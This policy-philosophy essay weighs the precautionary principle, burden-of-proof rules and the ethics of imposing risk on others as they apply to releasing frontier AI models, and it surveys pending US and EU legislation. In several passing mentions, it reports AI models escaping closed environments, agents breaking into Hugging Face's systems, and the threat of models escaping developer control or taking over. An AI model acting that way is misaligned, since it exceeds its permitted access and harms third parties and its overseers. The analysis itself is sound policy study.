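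Sunstein's most striking example is a proposal to cut the arsenic allowed in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The rule would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives a year or more than 100. Spending on that scale also makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. Researchers' estimates ranged from one extra death per $7 million of regulatory spending to one per $50 million. At $7 million per death, the rule would have caused nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these estimates, and researchers dispute whether such spending leads to deaths at all. His argument requires only that the rule might cause more deaths than it prevents.

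Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes the resulting dilemma. Critics say that the weak form is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong form contradicts itself. "Trivial" seems a little unfair, since companies and governments do ask for more proof to put off action. But a regulator that accepts the weak form still doesn't know which AI systems to refuse.

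### Repairing the principle

Defenders of the precautionary principle mostly agree that a threat must be realistic before it justifies precautions. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, reconciles this with another common idea, that people need less evidence to act against a greater catastrophe. Hopster first tests whether a threat is realistic, and lets its severity lower the standard of evidence only if it passes that test. Otherwise, anyone could justify any precaution by imagining something terrible enough. The fear that 5G phone masts will ruin people's health, for example, fails the test because it has no credible scientific basis, so the severity of the imagined harm doesn't matter.

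It is hard to say how strict the realism test should be. Turner and Hartzell point out that if it requires solid evidence, the principle will no longer apply when the science is uncertain, which is when people wanted to use it.

Steel revises the precautionary principle to answer Sunstein. He keeps the idea of *proportionality*, that stronger and more credible threats justify stronger measures, and defines it by two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid that precaution. *Efficiency* means choosing the cheapest precaution that meets the consistency requirement. He adds that scientific uncertainty is not a valid reason for endless delay.

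Suppose a government adopts the version "stop any activity that has a credible chance of causing a catastrophe" and considers making its own AI companies pause. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, careless ones will set the pace. If that is a credible route to catastrophe, the pause fails the consistency test. A pause that every leading country joined might pass, and so might a rule that companies must contain and closely monitor their models. If both passed, the more efficient one would be whichever cost less.

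Steel's test distinguishes some precautions from others, which Sunstein said the principle couldn't do. Sometimes no precaution passes. Steel accepts that the principle then can't justify acting, and suggests the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a possible example. In such cases a regulator has to decide on some other basis.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

*Maximin* is a rule for choosing without probabilities. The chooser picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who defends a limited use of the rule, illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. In one, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the other, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is obviously the better choice.

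Maximin leads to bad decisions in many other cases because it depends only on the worst outcomes. Sunstein imagines a technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would require a ban. A related rule, *minimax regret*, works better here. The chooser compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances, then picks the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Permitting the technology could leave people $10 million worse off than a ban, while banning it could cost them $2 billion, so this rule permits it. When the possible harm is 10,000 and the possible benefit is 100, both rules lead to refusal.

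Gardiner therefore uses maximin only under four conditions. Three come from the political philosopher John Rawls: nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes, the chooser cares relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to results that nobody can accept. Gardiner adds a fourth, that the outcomes must be realistic.

Economists have long objected that only someone with an infinite dislike of risk would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that the chooser knows the probabilities and ignores them, while maximin is meant for people who don't know them. He and Steel both take more seriously the objection that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Nobody needs a principle to recommend a precaution that prevents a possible catastrophe and sacrifices almost nothing, and real disputes are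 about precautions that require large sacrifices.

### Do Gardiner's conditions hold for advanced AI?

AI arguably meets the condition that the probability of harm is unknown, since Aaronson's and Häggström's estimates are far apart and nobody can show which is closer. But Sunstein thinks that complete uncertainty is rare and that regulators can usually find some range, such as 1% to 5%. A regulator confident of even the lower figure might not need maximin, because with a 1% chance of catastrophe the standard rule already requires refusal unless the benefit is at least one ninety-ninth as large as the harm.

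People disagree much more about whether the gains matter little. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade, and Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Anyone who believes this cares a great deal about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and someone with a fatal disease may not find that minimum acceptable. Russell replies that narrower systems can provide most of the benefits. Another possible reply is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. The economist Jonathan Aldred has developed this argument for the principle in general.

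The condition is much easier to meet for a pause, or for a ban on one especially dangerous kind of system, than for a permanent ban on all advanced AI. If Amodei is right, a permanent ban would give up enormous benefits. A two-year pause would give up two years of those benefits, which is a serious loss to people who will die in that time but a small one compared with extinction.

Almost everyone would call human extinction unacceptable. This condition also requires that the cautious option not lead to something just as bad, which is harder to meet. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, doubt that Rawls's reasoning transfers to real policy at all. Rawls described a thought experiment with one chooser and two well-defined options, whereas climate policy involves many governments, vague options, and remedies with serious dangers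 of their own.

AI policy has the same features. If a hostile rival would build the system anyway, a government may consider refusal the more dangerous choice. An enforceable agreement binding every country able to build such systems would come much closer to satisfying the condition.

The remaining condition in Hopster's test is realism, which requires good grounds to take a threat seriously but not proof that catastrophe is likely. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey is old for this field, but the evidence has grown stronger since, as models have broken out of closed environments and attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. It is hard to argue that there are no good grounds to take the threat seriously, even if a sceptic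 is right that a break-in at a software company is very far from the end of humanity.

Gardiner's rule is therefore a decent reason to hold back the most dangerous systems for a limited time, preferably by agreement between countries. It gives little support to refusing AI in general, because AI's gains are too large to ignore.

Sunstein reaches a similar position without insisting on all four conditions. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by guarding against it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly, even without probabilities. He warns that a society that paid to eliminate every conceivable catastrophe could run out of money for dangers that are 90% likely. But when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable,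 and AI is one of his examples. This is a concession to the precautionary approach he criticized in *The Paralyzing Principle*, although he objected there to applying precaution everywhere, and he still does not recommend that.

### How often precaution has been a false alarm

If precautions usually turn out to be needless, a regulator should hesitate before adding more. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner looked for needless precautions among 88 examples that somebody had described as overregulation or a needless scare. They counted an example as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

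Hansen and Tickner judged only four of the 88 cases to be examples of needless regulation. In 28 cases, including acid rain, they judged the risk to be real. In another 32, including mobile phones, they thought the evidence was still unsettled. Governments had never regulated 11 of the supposed dangers, such as the alleged link between the MMR vaccine and autism. In seven cases the critics had considered only some of the possible harms, and in six the precaution involved a trade-off between two risks.

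The four false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to allow irradiated food, a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and the American swine flu campaign of 1976. In the last case, a new strain infected soldiers at an army base and killed one, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the injection. The epidemic never came, but a rare nerve disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others, and officials suspended the programme.

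One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, which would have kept the choice open. Officials feared that distributing the vaccine would take too long once people began to fall ill. If so, waiting would have had little value. Even with hindsight, Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong.

They conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", which goes further than their evidence. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation. The count therefore shows that these critics chose many poor examples, but it doesn't show what share of all precautionary rules are mistakes. It may also miss the false alarms that matter most for AI, because when a regulator keeps a new product off the market, nobody uses it and evidence that it was safe may never appear.

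The classification is also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The number of false alarms depends most on how the 32 unsettled cases are treated. Hansen and Tickner require good evidence of safety before they call a precaution needless, so they leave all 32 out of the count. Someone who required good evidence of danger before calling a precaution justified would include them and find 36 false alarms instead of four.

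## Who has to prove what before release

A law on the release of AI models can ask for good evidence of safety or good evidence of danger. This choice affects the number of false alarms and also determines which models go on sale.

Such a law has to specify who bears the burden of proof, what they must prove, how strong the proof must be, who judges it, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. A politician's call for "safety testing" specifies at most part of what must be proved.

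### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a law allows at most one serious failure per 10,000 tasks, and a company's new model has finished 10,000 test tasks without any. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so the rate may be well below the limit or as much as three times the limit.

The same evidence can keep the same model off the market or let it be sold, depending on who has the burden of proof. If the company has to show with 95% confidence that the model meets the limit, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. It has only a third of that, so the model stays off the market. If the government has to show that the model exceeds the limit, it has no failures to cite, so the model goes on sale.

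The other points can also change the verdict. If the law required only 50% confidence, about 6,900 clean trials would be enough, so the company would win even with the burden of proof. If the company only had to run 10,000 trials and publish the results, it would already have complied. If the regulator had to decide within 30 days or let the release go ahead, the company could win because the regulator was short of staff.

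OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 contains a deadline of this kind. It would require developers to submit frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if it did not finish testing in time. Developers would have to help produce the evidence, but they could still release a model if the evidence was inconclusive.

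### Medicines and chemicals

American drug law once had a similar deadline. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were poor but at first had no evidence that the drug was dangerous, so she kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. By the time the company gave up in 1962, doctors abroad had found that thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress then changed the law so that a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The FDA must refuse if the tests fail to show that the drug is safe. The company must also provide substantial evidence from controlled trials that the drug works for its stated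 use.

A default like the old one still applies to the first tests on people. A company may begin a trial 30 days after notifying the FDA unless the agency objects. A few closely monitored volunteers can therefore take a drug before there is good evidence for it, while everyone else has to wait for that evidence. An AI law could make the same distinction between monitored use by a few people and general release.

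Europe's chemicals regulation of 2006, REACH, has a rule that sounds just as strict, "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must first register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. But the agency first checks only that the file is complete, not that the data are good, and the company can go ahead if it hears nothing within three weeks. A chemical can go on sale even if complete data leave its danger uncertain, and authorities that want to restrict it have to show an unacceptable risk. Companies need permission only for listed substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer.

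### The AI laws already passed

The EU's AI Act resembles the ordinary chemicals rule more than the drug rule. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) notes that the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks during development, sale and use. Providers don't need permission to release a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them. It can also demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but it has to justify the demand. Before releasing a model, companies that have signed a voluntary code of practice send the Commission a report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable.

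California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new model by the time they release it. It does not give any official the power to refuse a release. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

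New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden a large developer to release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, replaces the ban with duties much like California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, and a newer one in Illinois, as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

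### The proposals before Congress

Several federal proposals would go further than the states. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. On 2 December, three House members released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service.

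| Rule | Who must prove | What | How strongly | To whom | Model with inconclusive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | Company | Drug is safe and works | Adequate tests; substantial evidence that it works | FDA | Refused |
| REACH registration | Company | It has the required data | Complete file | Chemicals agency | Allowed |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Commission, to restrict a model | Restriction is needed | "Necessary and appropriate" | EU courts, if the provider sues | Allowed |
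| SB 53 and RAISE | Nobody; developers disclose | No proof of safety | No standard | Public and state officials | Allowed |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary, to stop a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Written finding | Hearing, then federal courts | Allowed |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Foreseeable, imminent catastrophe | Court decides without deference | Federal court | Allowed |
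| SAFE AI Act draft | Mainly the developer | Model meets government standards | Depends on the standards | Government evaluators | Depends on the standards |

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the biggest developers to hire licensed private evaluators to judge whether their precautions are acceptable. It defines acceptable precautions as ones that make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is close to the expected-value rule for permission, and evaluators would have the same trouble estimating the probability it requires.

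The Commerce Secretary would have the power to stop a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, use or release for 45 days on a preliminary determination. A final order requires a written finding of imminent risk and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. If the developer contests an order, the Secretary has to justify it. A strong suspicion could therefore stop a model for 45 days but no longer, a limit that makes much less sense if the missing evidence takes a year to collect than if it takes a month.

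Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version leaves in place stronger state laws that the July version would have overridden, but still contains no binding federal safety standards.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, officials would find it harder to stop a model. They would need an order from a federal judge, and to get one the Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer,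 its users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not direct the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because an official who can stop a model on suspicion can also stop one to punish a company the president dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft partly to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". But judges could guard against that by reviewing a refusal afterwards, so the government wouldn't first have to prove that disaster is imminent. Hashim does credit the draft with good security provisions and with ways of handling escaped models and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

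The SAFE AI Act comes closer to making developers prove safety. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside the companies, test models before internal use and before release, and hold them to government standards. The Commerce Secretary could also block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Whether the model with 10,000 clean trials would pass depends on standards that nobody has written yet. It would fail a standard that required showing a failure rate below one in 10,000, but pass one that required finishing 10,000 tasks without a serious failure. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, as saying that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework", which would fit either standard. Most of the act would take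 effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has called for FDA-style approval of AI. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would likewise require developers to get approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have allowed developers to release AI only if they took part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

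The analogy with drugs is imperfect. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure, and the trials test that use. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so a regulator would have to choose which ones to test or approve them one at a time. Drug companies also have to show that their products work. An AI regulator that copied this requirement would have to assess a model's benefits as well as its harms. Only the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits with risks comes close to this.

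### Suing instead of licensing

In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell set out the classic comparison between holding companies liable for harm and regulating them in advance. Liability works well when a company knows more about its product's risks than a regulator does, because the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge. It also avoids blocking safe products by mistake, since nobody has to predict which products will do harm. Shavell thought regulation worked better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or might escape a lawsuit, for instance because victims could not trace the harm to its source.

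The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue over products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. As Singhal notes, it treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The directive relieves victims of some of the burden of proof, but only after harm has occurred.

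It has gaps that matter for AI. Only people can claim under it, not companies, so it would not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Unless a country opts out, a manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that AI developers may find very useful. The SAFE AI Act would address some of these problems in the United States by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

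Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that it could never pay for. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could spend $1 billion on a precaution that removes a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The precaution prevents $10 billion of expected harm, ten times its cost. But the company can't lose more than the $50 billion it has, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only 1% of that, or $500 million. If it cares only about its own losses, it won't buy the precaution.

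Compulsory insurance helps up to a point, because insurers have a reason to check what they insure. American nuclear operators must carry it, but the law caps the industry's liability at roughly $16 billion per accident. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when a small accident reveals that a company was risking a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. A break-in that cost its victim $10 million might then cost the developer billions. This would put pressure on companies before a disaster, even one like human extinction that would leave nobody to sue, but only if a smaller accident came first and a court could estimate the chance of the larger one.

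Liability therefore seems the better tool for harms like bad medical advice or a deleted database, where victims can find the company and the company can pay. It cannot replace a check before release when the possible harm is a pandemic. Lawmakers could use both. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the duty of care under discussion in the Senate would give federal courts a role.

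### An impossible proof on either side

Critics of prior approval object that it requires developers to prove a negative. Lawyers call an impossible requirement of this kind a *devil's proof*. Courts usually remedy it by moving the burden of proof to the other side, or by letting the side that bears the burden see the other side's evidence.

Shifting the burden of proof to the government doesn't help much with AI. To show before release that a model will soon cause a catastrophe, the government must predict behaviour that the developer can't predict, while knowing less about the model. If neither side can prove its case, whichever side has the burden of proof loses. Legislators who accept the objection to requiring proof of safety should worry just as much about requiring proof of imminent danger.

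A better remedy is to require less, such as a failure rate that realistic tests can support. Whoever checks the tests also needs the developer's records. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give evaluators access to unredacted material at any time.

### Who can afford to comply

Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture is mainly about fixed costs. If approval costs $20 million per model, it adds 0.2% to the cost of a $10 billion model but doubles the cost of a $20 million one. An approval system could then protect large companies from competition even if no official meant it to.

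The FRONTIER Act deals with this by exempting smaller companies. In the July version, a developer has to hire an evaluator only if, over three years, it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A startup that adapts small models for dentists would fall far below both thresholds. But the official in charge could only raise the thresholds, not lower them, so if training became cheap enough for a small company to build a dangerous model, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

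Large companies could also gain influence over the people who check them. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price, Hashim reports. Banks had a similar arrangement with credit-rating agencies before 2008. They paid the agencies to rate mortgage bonds, and many of the bonds that got top ratings later failed. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to have a licence, and a congressional watchdog would report on their independence every year. That should help, although developers would still choose and pay the evaluators. ARI and its allies want audits to be mandatory and independent. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would not depend on developers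 for fees, but some might hope to work for those developers later.

### Models that anyone can download

A strict rule would probably restrict open-weight models most, because their developers publish the weights. A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, add safeguards quickly or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, other people can train the safeguards away, and an emergency order can't recall the copies they have downloaded. A developer might therefore be able to show that a paid service is safe enough, but not that publishing the same model would be.

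This would be a real loss, because researchers use open weights to study how models work, small companies build on them, and they give people who distrust the few large developers an alternative. Defenders of open models argue that regulators should count only the danger a model adds to what is already available. The definition of catastrophic risk in the July FRONTIER Act partly adopts this approach. It excludes information that people could find in similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is also an AI model of this kind. A developer could cite a textbook but not a rival's model, which prevents each developer from using the last one's release to justify its own.

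The same bill counts publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification, so a developer would have to assess the risk again even if the model had been on sale for a year. This seems fair, because publication removes most of the safeguards the first assessment relied on. The rule also exempts weak models, since the bill covers only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. However, no American law can stop a developer in another country from publishing weights, and a strict rule at home might lead people to use foreign models instead.

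### Developers who set and judge their own limits

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but lets them decide which thresholds to include. The July FRONTIER Act would let regulators set minimum requirements for frameworks, but companies would still identify their own risk thresholds. A law that lets companies write their own commitments rewards vague ones unless someone else sets a minimum, because a company can be fined for breaking a promise to stop at a clear limit, but a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is hard to break.

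Singhal thinks such laws entrench a confusion between safety and security. Following an international standard, he defines safety as freedom from risk that society would not tolerate. He defines security as keeping a system inside boundaries its owner has drawn. By these definitions, a framework can show that a model stayed within the company's limits but not that the remaining risk is acceptable to the public. He cites Meta's framework, under which the company goes ahead only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable.

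He is right about who decides, but published limits still have some value. Outsiders can compare them and see when a company loosens them, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and employees can report a breach. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer that made such a change would have 30 days to publish its reasons but would not have to persuade anyone that they were good.

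## Putting people at risk without their consent

Developers, officials and judges help decide whether an AI model goes on sale, but most of the people it could harm have no say. Many philosophers think that *risk imposition*, exposing other people to a chance of harm, can wrong them even if the harm never happens. It isn't obvious what those people could complain about, though, since they lose nothing if the model does no damage.

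### The taxi driver and the bridge

In August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström asked readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compared the driver's choice with Sam Altman's. Altman could give millions of people a useful product, at some risk that the model would take control from humans and perhaps kill them all.

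Häggström also lists differences between the cases and thinks they all give Altman more reason for restraint. The passengers know the odds of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI. An AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also kill eight billion people rather than four people. The driver also asks the passengers first, whereas Altman has asked hardly anyone.

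The larger benefits of AI could weaken the analogy. For a passenger with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of death means losing 146 days of life on average, about 42,000 times the five minutes saved, so the jump would be a very bad choice even if the passenger consented. But if a model could help cure common diseases, some people might gain more than 146 days from it and accept the same risk. Altman could also argue that if he doesn't take the risk, a rival will impose it on the same people, which a taxi driver couldn't claim. However, people can't opt out of the risk from a dangerous AI the way passengers can get out of a taxi if they distrust the driver.

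Now suppose the driver jumps without asking while the passengers are asleep, and lands safely. Nobody is hurt or frightened, and everyone arrives early. Most people would still say the driver wronged the passengers.

### Wronged but unharmed

In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) discusses a similar case in which someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping victim. The gun doesn't fire and the victim never finds out. No amount of fun for the player could justify this, a bystander could use force to stop it, and the state could punish it. Smith takes these as signs that the player has infringed the victim's rights.

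Some philosophers, such as Claire Finkelstein, explain what is wrong with putting people at risk without their consent by saying that a risk is itself a kind of harm. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) sets out an objection from the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. Suppose a quarter of the men who breathe a certain chemical at work fall ill because of a physical trait. Each man either has the trait or lacks it. The 25% figure reflects what the doctors don't know, and it doesn't itself harm any of the men. Thomas Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* likewise rejects three recent attempts to show that risks are harms.

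The first atomic bomb test is a real example. Some physicists had worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Häggström quotes their 1946 report, which found this very unlikely but still called further work "highly desirable". People now know that it could not have happened, so on Perry's view the physicists did no harm by exposing the world to this risk. But they didn't know that when they set off the bomb, and people could reasonably object to being exposed to the risk. A developer who releases a model that turns out to be harmless could face the same objection.

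### The problem of paralysis

If people have a right not to be put at risk, almost everything anyone does infringes it. Someone who makes toast could start a fire that kills a neighbour. Smith thinks the chance is at most about one in billions, but not zero. Driving past a pedestrian is more dangerous. Philosophers call this the *problem of paralysis*, because a strict right against risk would leave people free to do almost nothing. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a chance of harm can violate someone's rights, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later doubted that people have a right against every risk.

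In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) defends the right not to be put at risk without consent, but denies that rights are absolute. Suppose you suddenly need a drug to stay alive, and the only supply belongs to a neighbour who is on holiday. You may take what you need, but you infringe the neighbour's property rights and owe compensation. McCarthy thinks people may infringe a right when the good they do sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so the benefit of making breakfast is enough to justify the tiny risk from a toaster.

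Smith objects that, on this view, a right doesn't seem worth much, since someone may infringe it for a slice of toast. The view is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows the probability of harm. But McCarthy adds a condition that doesn't depend on that probability. Even people who may infringe a right should first seek consent, unless asking would be unduly onerous. A driver can't consult everyone who lives along the road. An AI company can't ask everybody either, but it plans a release for months and could ask a legislature.

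### Thresholds and compensation

A simpler way to avoid paralysis is to say that people have a right only against *high* risks, for example any chance of death above one in 500,000, but this would allow some acts that are plainly wrong. It would allow making toast, but also putting one bullet in one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, picking a revolver at random, spinning the cylinder and firing at a stranger. The chance of killing the stranger is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold.

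A threshold also encourages spreading a risk over more people. In an example that Smith takes from McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a one-in-1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, which gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold of one in 500,000 forbids dumping in the pond but allows dumping in the river. Yet if the million risks are independent, dumping in the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

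Releasing a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would also fall below this threshold, because each of the eight billion people exposed would face a one-in-a-million risk. A threshold is more useful at higher probabilities. Aaronson's 2% is 10,000 times as high as one in 500,000, and it is hard to think of a plausible threshold that would allow a stranger to impose that risk.

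Perhaps people may impose risks on others if they compensate them. Someone who exposes you to a 10% chance of losing $100 could give you $10 now, or promise you $100 if the loss occurs. McCarthy argues that the promise compensates you just as fully if it is certain to be kept. It is also usually more practical, because money rarely changes hands and nobody has to know the probability. A careless toast-maker, for example, would pay only after a fire. Liability law already works much like this, but neither fully compensates people when a company could never pay for the harm.

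A developer that risked extinction would therefore have to pay everyone in advance. HSE's 2001 figure of about £1 million for preventing one death implies a payment of £1 per person for a one-in-a-million risk, or £8 billion for the whole world. For a 1% risk, the payment would be £10,000 per person, or £80 trillion in total. This is a rough calculation, because HSE's figure applies to small risks in Britain and people would probably demand proportionately more to accept a large one. Paying people also doesn't mean they have consented. If the taxi driver paid each sleeping passenger £10,000 before jumping the bridge, the passengers could still object that they never agreed to the risk.

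### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, rejects the usual method of adding up everybody's risks and benefits because it ignores who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths rather than ten, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him.

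A rule that nobody may be exposed to a risk without a greater benefit to themselves is too strict. A pedestrian in Stockholm gains nothing from a stranger's drive across town, so this rule would stop all traffic. Hansson therefore judges whole systems of risk. The pedestrian and the stranger put up with each other's cars. People who live beside one factory may use products from another that pollutes somebody else's air. The exchange must also be fair, or a society could give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final rule allows a risk only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed.

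Making toast easily passes this test, because the neighbours make toast too. Frontier AI does less well, because ordinary people don't expose AI developers to a comparable risk in return. The benefits would have to come in another form, such as better medicine or cheaper goods. A farmer in Malawi who never uses a model bears the same risk of extinction as an OpenAI shareholder but will probably receive much less. Governments could improve the exchange by taxing the profits and sharing them widely.

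That could make it fair for people to bear ordinary risks from AI, such as fraud or accidents. The argument is less convincing for extinction. People accept a system of exchange partly because someone who loses today can expect to benefit later, and after extinction no one would be left to benefit.

### Before and after the outcome

*Contractualists*, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare the strongest complaint any one person would have under each rule, and they don't add complaints together. So they think it is wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as strong as his. In *Contractualism and risk imposition*, Lenman (2008) thinks this approach seems well suited to explaining why people might reasonably accept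 a *risk* of a harm that nobody may inflict on them directly, though he finds it hard to say what counts as "directly".

Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's complaints before or after the outcome is known. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates the dispute with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99.

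Frick judges the vaccines *ex ante*, or before the outcome, and prefers the second because it is in every child's interest. A contractualist who judges *ex post*, or by the outcome, prefers the first. About 1,000 children will die if the second vaccine is used, and each of them will have a stronger complaint than any child whose leg is paralysed under the first.

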